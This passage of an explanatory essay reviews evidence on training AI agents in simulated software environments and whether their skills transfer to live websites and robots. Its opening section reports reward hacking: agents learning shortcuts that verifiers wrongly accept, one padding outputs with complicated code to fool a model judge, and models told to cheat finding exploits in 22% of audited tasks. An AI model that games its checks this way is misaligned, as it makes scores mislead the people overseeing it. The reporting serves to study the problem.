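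Training can turn one chance discovery of this kind into a habit. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts at a task. In 99 it works honestly and succeeds about 20% of the time. In the other it finds a shortcut that the verifier always wrongly accepts. The average reward is about 0.21, so the shortcut scores 0.79 above average, while the honest attempts together score slightly below it. Training therefore makes the shortcut more common in the next round. The average reward rises, and the agent appears to be improving to anyone watching only the score.

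This happened to an assistant agent in a training run reported in *Gaia2* (2026), where a model judge did part of the scoring. The agent learned to fill its outputs with increasingly complicated code, which led the judge to pass them by mistake. The developers stopped this by adding a check on output style.

Exploitable checks are common even in published tests. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes an audit of 1,860 command-line tasks for agents, drawn from five collections. The auditors asked three leading models to cheat, without showing them the checks' code. The models found a way in 409 tasks, or 22%. In Terminal Bench 2.0, a widely used collection, they found a way in 47 of 89 tasks. They often found several exploits in the same task, so fixing one may leave others open. Models that aren't told to cheat would presumably find fewer exploits,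 at least at first. But reinforcement learning runs each task many times and rewards any method that passes the check, so it is a kind of search for exploits.

The database check in Luan's lab is stricter than many of these and would defeat the crudest tricks. But it depends on the specification, which someone has to get right for thousands of tasks.

### Making enough good gyms

Luan's plan assumes that a lab can build very many good gyms. The people Barber and Denain interviewed were less sure. They said resistance to gaming was the most important mark of quality, and one founder said achieving it takes "many many iterations". A researcher at one lab complained that "what everyone does is vibe code a buggy website which isn't useful", meaning that people have AI write a replica without checking it properly.

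Money is probably not the main obstacle for a company of Amazon's size. Interviewees put the usual cost of a task at $200 to $2,000, so 10,000 tasks would cost between $2 million and $20 million. A careful copy of a complex product such as Slack might add $300,000. The startup Mechanize estimated that developers spend about $2,400 on computing per task during training, which is more than the task itself usually costs, so a cheap but broken task can waste more money than it saved.

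Finding people who can write and check the tasks at that scale is harder. Contractors may use a language model to do the work, and someone has to verify what they deliver. One founder called maintaining quality while scaling the "number one bottleneck" and said that experts were not that difficult to find, but "managing them and doing quality control is hard".

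## Evidence on whether skills learned in simulation carry over

A gym is useful only if the skills an agent learns there work in software outside it. Researchers call this transfer. Luan made three claims about it, some firmer than others.

In February 2025, Jacob Efron, the host of Unsupervised Learning, asked whether training on checkable problems would produce models that were brilliant at maths and coding but couldn't tell a joke. Luan replied that "these models are better at generalizing than you think". His evidence was narrower than that claim. He saw signs in the work of the Chinese lab DeepSeek that practice on checkable problems also helps with "some slightly fuzzier problems" in a similar domain. In August he cautiously extended this to robotics, telling Heath, "I don't see why this wouldn't also generalize to robotics."

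These claims involve several kinds of transfer, and an agent can succeed at one and fail at the next. An agent that has practised on a simulated airline site might face a new booking on the same site, on a simulated site it has never seen, or on a real airline's live site. Controlling a robot is a further step.

### New situations in familiar software

An agent's improvement is easiest to show on the software it practised on. In *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents*, Chen, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues describe an Apple agent trained in AppWorld, a simulated set of apps that it operates through direct commands. The agent beat OpenAI's much larger o1 model by 9 percentage points in AppWorld. It had learned to consult the documentation and recover from setbacks, which should be useful elsewhere, but the result doesn't show whether these habits carry over.

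*Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) tests Luan's claim that copying breaks down in unfamiliar situations. Some models only copied expert demonstrations. Others first tried actions of their own at each step of a demonstration, and then learned to predict what those actions had caused, such as an error message after an invalid date. The training penalty was the usual one for next-token prediction, applied to consequences:

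penalty = −log p(resulting state, given the previous state and the action)

In ALFWorld, a simulated household described in text, an 8-billion-parameter model that learned only by copying succeeded 80.5% of the time in familiar settings and 63.3% in unfamiliar ones. The version that also learned from its own actions scored 85.9% and 78.1%, so its drop in unfamiliar settings was less than half as large. That was the best case. With two smaller models, learning from their own actions added 3 and 6 points in unfamiliar settings, and on WebArena-Lite, a set of simulated websites, every version succeeded less than 9% of the time.

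The result supports Luan's view that agents need to see what their actions cause. But the models learned this through next-token prediction, without a verifier or a reward, so at least some of the benefit he expects from trial and error comes from the data and doesn't require reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning helped afterwards, and the models that had learned from their own actions generally ended up performing better than those that had only copied.

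### Websites and programs the agent has never seen

Luan wants agents that can handle any software, so tests on unseen programs matter more to his case. In *Agent World Model*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write 1,000 small applications, each with its own database. They trained agents only in these applications and report strong generalization to three outside tests that had played no part in the design. However, the agents called software tools directly, and the training tasks did not include clicking, page navigation or signing in. An agent trained this way would have had no practice with the signed-out expense page that Mishra showed.

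In *WebGym*, Bai, Taymanov and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, as an agent that works from screenshots. They used a pool of about 292,000 tasks on nearly 128,000 websites. They tested the agent on 1,167 tasks, each from a different site, and removed all of those sites from the training set. The success rate on the test rose from 26.2% to 42.9%.

They also varied the training set. When they removed half the subject areas, the best score fell from 34.5% to 31.0%. There were still far more tasks than the agent had time to attempt, so the loss probably came from the narrower range of subjects. Training only on easy tasks worked better than favouring hard ones, apparently because the easy tasks covered many more sites. These results support Luan's wish for a very large number of gyms. But more than a quarter of the total improvement came from lowering the limit on steps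 per attempt, which had nothing to do with variety.

The training method also blurs Luan's distinction between copying and practice. Bai and colleagues kept only the agent's successful attempts and trained the model to repeat them. They point out that this is equivalent to behavioural cloning, except that the model copies itself and keeps producing new attempts to copy.

WebGym's agent practised on live websites, though. Its results show that skills carry over from some real sites to others, but not whether they carry over from a replica to a real site.

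### From replicas to live websites

The best public test of that step comes from Apple. In *Weblica*, Kar, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) built two kinds of practice site. The first kind were recordings of real websites that could be replayed offline. The second were new websites, written by an AI coding tool, that covered common skills such as filling in forms and picking dates. The researchers reserved 2,560 of the generated sites for training. They started with the same Qwen model as WebGym and tested it on three sets of live websites and on generated sites it had not seen.

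| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Online-Mind2Web (varied live sites) | 28.6% | 39.2% |
| DeepShop (live shopping sites) | 24.1% | 34.2% |
| WebTailBench (less common tasks on live sites) | 21.8% | 33.5% |
| Unseen generated sites | 56.9% | 70.6% |

The average gain was 10.8 points on live sites and 13.7 on generated ones, so most of the improvement carried over. The model mainly became better at deciding what to do, while its ability to locate things on the screen hardly changed. Unlike the original model, it also made good use of a longer step limit.

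The agent didn't learn everything in simulation. Before practising there, it copied about 52,000 successful trajectories from a larger model, apparently collected on live sites. At every model size, however, the practice improved performance more than the copying had. The researchers also chose which skills to simulate by studying attempts at Online-Mind2Web, one of the three live tests. That could have inflated the score on that test, but the gains on the other two were about as large.

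The agent was still far from the reliability Luan wants. It completed 39.2% of Online-Mind2Web tasks on a single attempt and 68.8% at least once in eight attempts, so it could do many tasks but not consistently.

### How realistic a gym has to be

Luan's lab put a lot of effort into making its simulations realistic. Making Mind's *Building Reinforcement Learning (RL) Gyms to Shape Agent Learning with Jason Laster* (2026) features the engineer who led the lab's work on gyms. The episode argues that simulations capturing every quirk of an interface matter more than thousands of basic ones.

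Weblica's results don't fit that view well. Its generated sites were simple, with no server behind them, yet agents that practised only on these sites scored 39.2% on Online-Mind2Web, compared with 35.3% for agents that practised only on recordings of real sites. The agents trained on generated sites also did better on WebTailBench, while those trained on recordings did slightly better on DeepShop. A recording looks exactly like the original but can only replay what it captured, whereas a generated site can respond when an agent makes a mistake. How a gym responds may matter more than how it looks, which would fit the lab's requirement that agents be able to explore. Neither kind was a careful, fully working replica like the ones the lab wanted, so the comparison doesn't show whether the lab's extra effort produced better agents.

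Developers can even train an agent without building a site. In DreamGym, a system from Meta, a language model describes in text what each action would cause. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, tested it on WebShop, a shopping benchmark. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 80,000 actions in WebShop itself reached 65.0%. The same model trained only on DreamGym's descriptions reached 63.9%, and adding 5,000 actions in WebShop raised that to 75.0%. This still required some interaction data, because DreamGym's language model had first learned from recorded trajectories.

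DreamGym's results were much less impressive on WebArena-Lite. The paper's text gives a success rate above 30%, but its table lists rates of 9.1% to 14.5% for agents trained purely in DreamGym.

A simulator can also create difficulties that real software rarely produces. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports that deliberately adding them raised scores on two agent benchmarks by 12.3 and 16.3 points, far more than ordinary simulation did. Agents trained in entirely fictional worlds also improved at real search tasks. One advantage of the invented facts was that an agent couldn't mistake them for knowledge about the real world.

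### What maths and coding practice adds

The only transfer result in Amazon AGI Lab's April 2026 recipe comes from training outside gyms. The lab compared a model with a version that had extra training on maths and coding reasoning, but not on web tasks. The second version did better on the lab's internal web tests. In one example, the original model kept scrolling in search of customer reviews and then gave up, while the second version inferred that they were probably under "Marketing" and then "User Content".

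This fits Luan's claim that models generalise well, since maths and code are easy to check and have little to do with using websites. It is harder to reconcile with his claim that agents need interaction data, because some of the skill of using a website can evidently come from data with no websites in it. The lab described reasoning as the way an agent "stays alive outside its training distribution", and so credited reasoning with much of what Luan expected gyms to provide.

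The size of the improvement is unclear. The lab reported relative improvements, and a 20% relative gain could mean a rise from 10% to 12% or from 50% to 60%. It said only that it "often" saw an improvement, and it didn't name the model or say how much extra data it used. It also didn't compare the result with an equal amount of practice in gyms, the comparison that would test Luan's argument.

The lab still considered web practice necessary, but warned that too much narrow practice can weaken a model's reasoning. It recommended continuing to mix in reasoning data. Transfer can therefore be negative, since an agent can improve in its gyms while getting worse at planning other tasks.

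The experiments provide less evidence on the fuzzier problems Luan mentioned. Weblica used a model as the judge because many web tasks have no simple automatic check, and the model's verdicts agreed with people's 88% of the time. But tasks such as finding a product or changing a profile still have fairly definite outcomes. None of these studies tests whether practice in gyms makes an agent better at giving legal advice or answering an angry customer.

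### From software to robots

In February 2025, Luan said that digital agents offered a chance to solve some of the hard problems of physical agents, such as robots, before anyone paid for real-world equipment.

The strongest support comes from *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026). Aggarwal and Welleck entered one computer-use agent in four contests at a computer-vision conference, covering navigation through simulated buildings and picking out objects in 3D scans and videos. For each contest, they built a program that showed the scene on a screen and provided controls. The agent, which ran on Google's Gemini Flash models, operated the controls with the mouse and keyboard, as it would in any other program. It placed first, second, third and sixth.

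The agent needed no special training for the contests, so general computer skills carried over to tasks about physical space. But the contests involved no physical robots, and specialised vision models in the programs handled some steps, such as tracing an object's outline after the agent clicked on it. The experiment also doesn't show what produced the agent's skills, because it used finished Gemini models and didn't compare versions trained with and without gyms.

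DreamGym provides evidence that transfer between environments is limited. Agents trained on one of its web benchmarks did fairly well on the other, beating models trained to imitate demonstrations from that second benchmark. Their performance dropped sharply in the ALFWorld household, even though ALFWorld is text-based and requires no motor control. A real robot would also have to react in time to events such as a falling cup, whereas a web page usually stays the same until the agent's next click.

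### Benchmarks and customer results

Bai and colleagues class REAL Bench, the public test suite built on Div Garg's replicas, among tests that use artificial websites. This makes it a limited way to compare Nova Act with its rivals. A lead on REAL Bench shows that an agent can handle replicas, and an agent trained on similar ones would have an advantage that might not extend to live sites.

Luan distrusted benchmarks. He told Heath that they had become "just people studying for the exam" and compared them to the competition over megapixels in early digital cameras, which had little to do with photo quality.

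He preferred to cite customers, as when he contrasted 95% reliability for some Nova Act users with 60% for rival agents. The figures may well be accurate, but they can't show what the gyms contributed. He gave no source for the 60% and didn't say whether the agents had attempted the same jobs. Nova Act's customers also chose their own procedures and could refine their scripts until they worked. A company that runs the same 93-step routine every day is measuring reliability in familiar software, which is valuable but isn't evidence that skills carried over from simulation.

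When Luan gave these figures, he described large-scale practice in gyms as "what's up ahead", so customers had reached 95% before most of that training took place.

### The one-year forecast

Luan forecast a "GPT for RL agents" moment within a year, a period that ended in August 2026. He said at the time that his lab had a team for every step of the problem and that "things are just starting to work".

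Amazon does not appear to have published a result showing that skills learned in simulation carry over. The lab's April recipe included no scores from before and after training in gyms. Luan's forecast seems to have failed as a prediction about his own lab.

Luan was closer to right about the field. Aggarwal and Welleck report that by November 2026, the strongest agents did about as well through the screen as with direct commands. Two years earlier, computer-use agents had struggled to click accurately and lagged far behind agents that used direct commands. They credit better training in locating things on a screen, then environments for reinforcement learning, then faster interaction. This is their interpretation of the history, and they don't measure how much each contributed.

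Other developers have adopted the method. Wang and colleagues note that DeepSeek built thousands of practice environments for its V3.2 model, though it released neither the environments nor the system that generated them.
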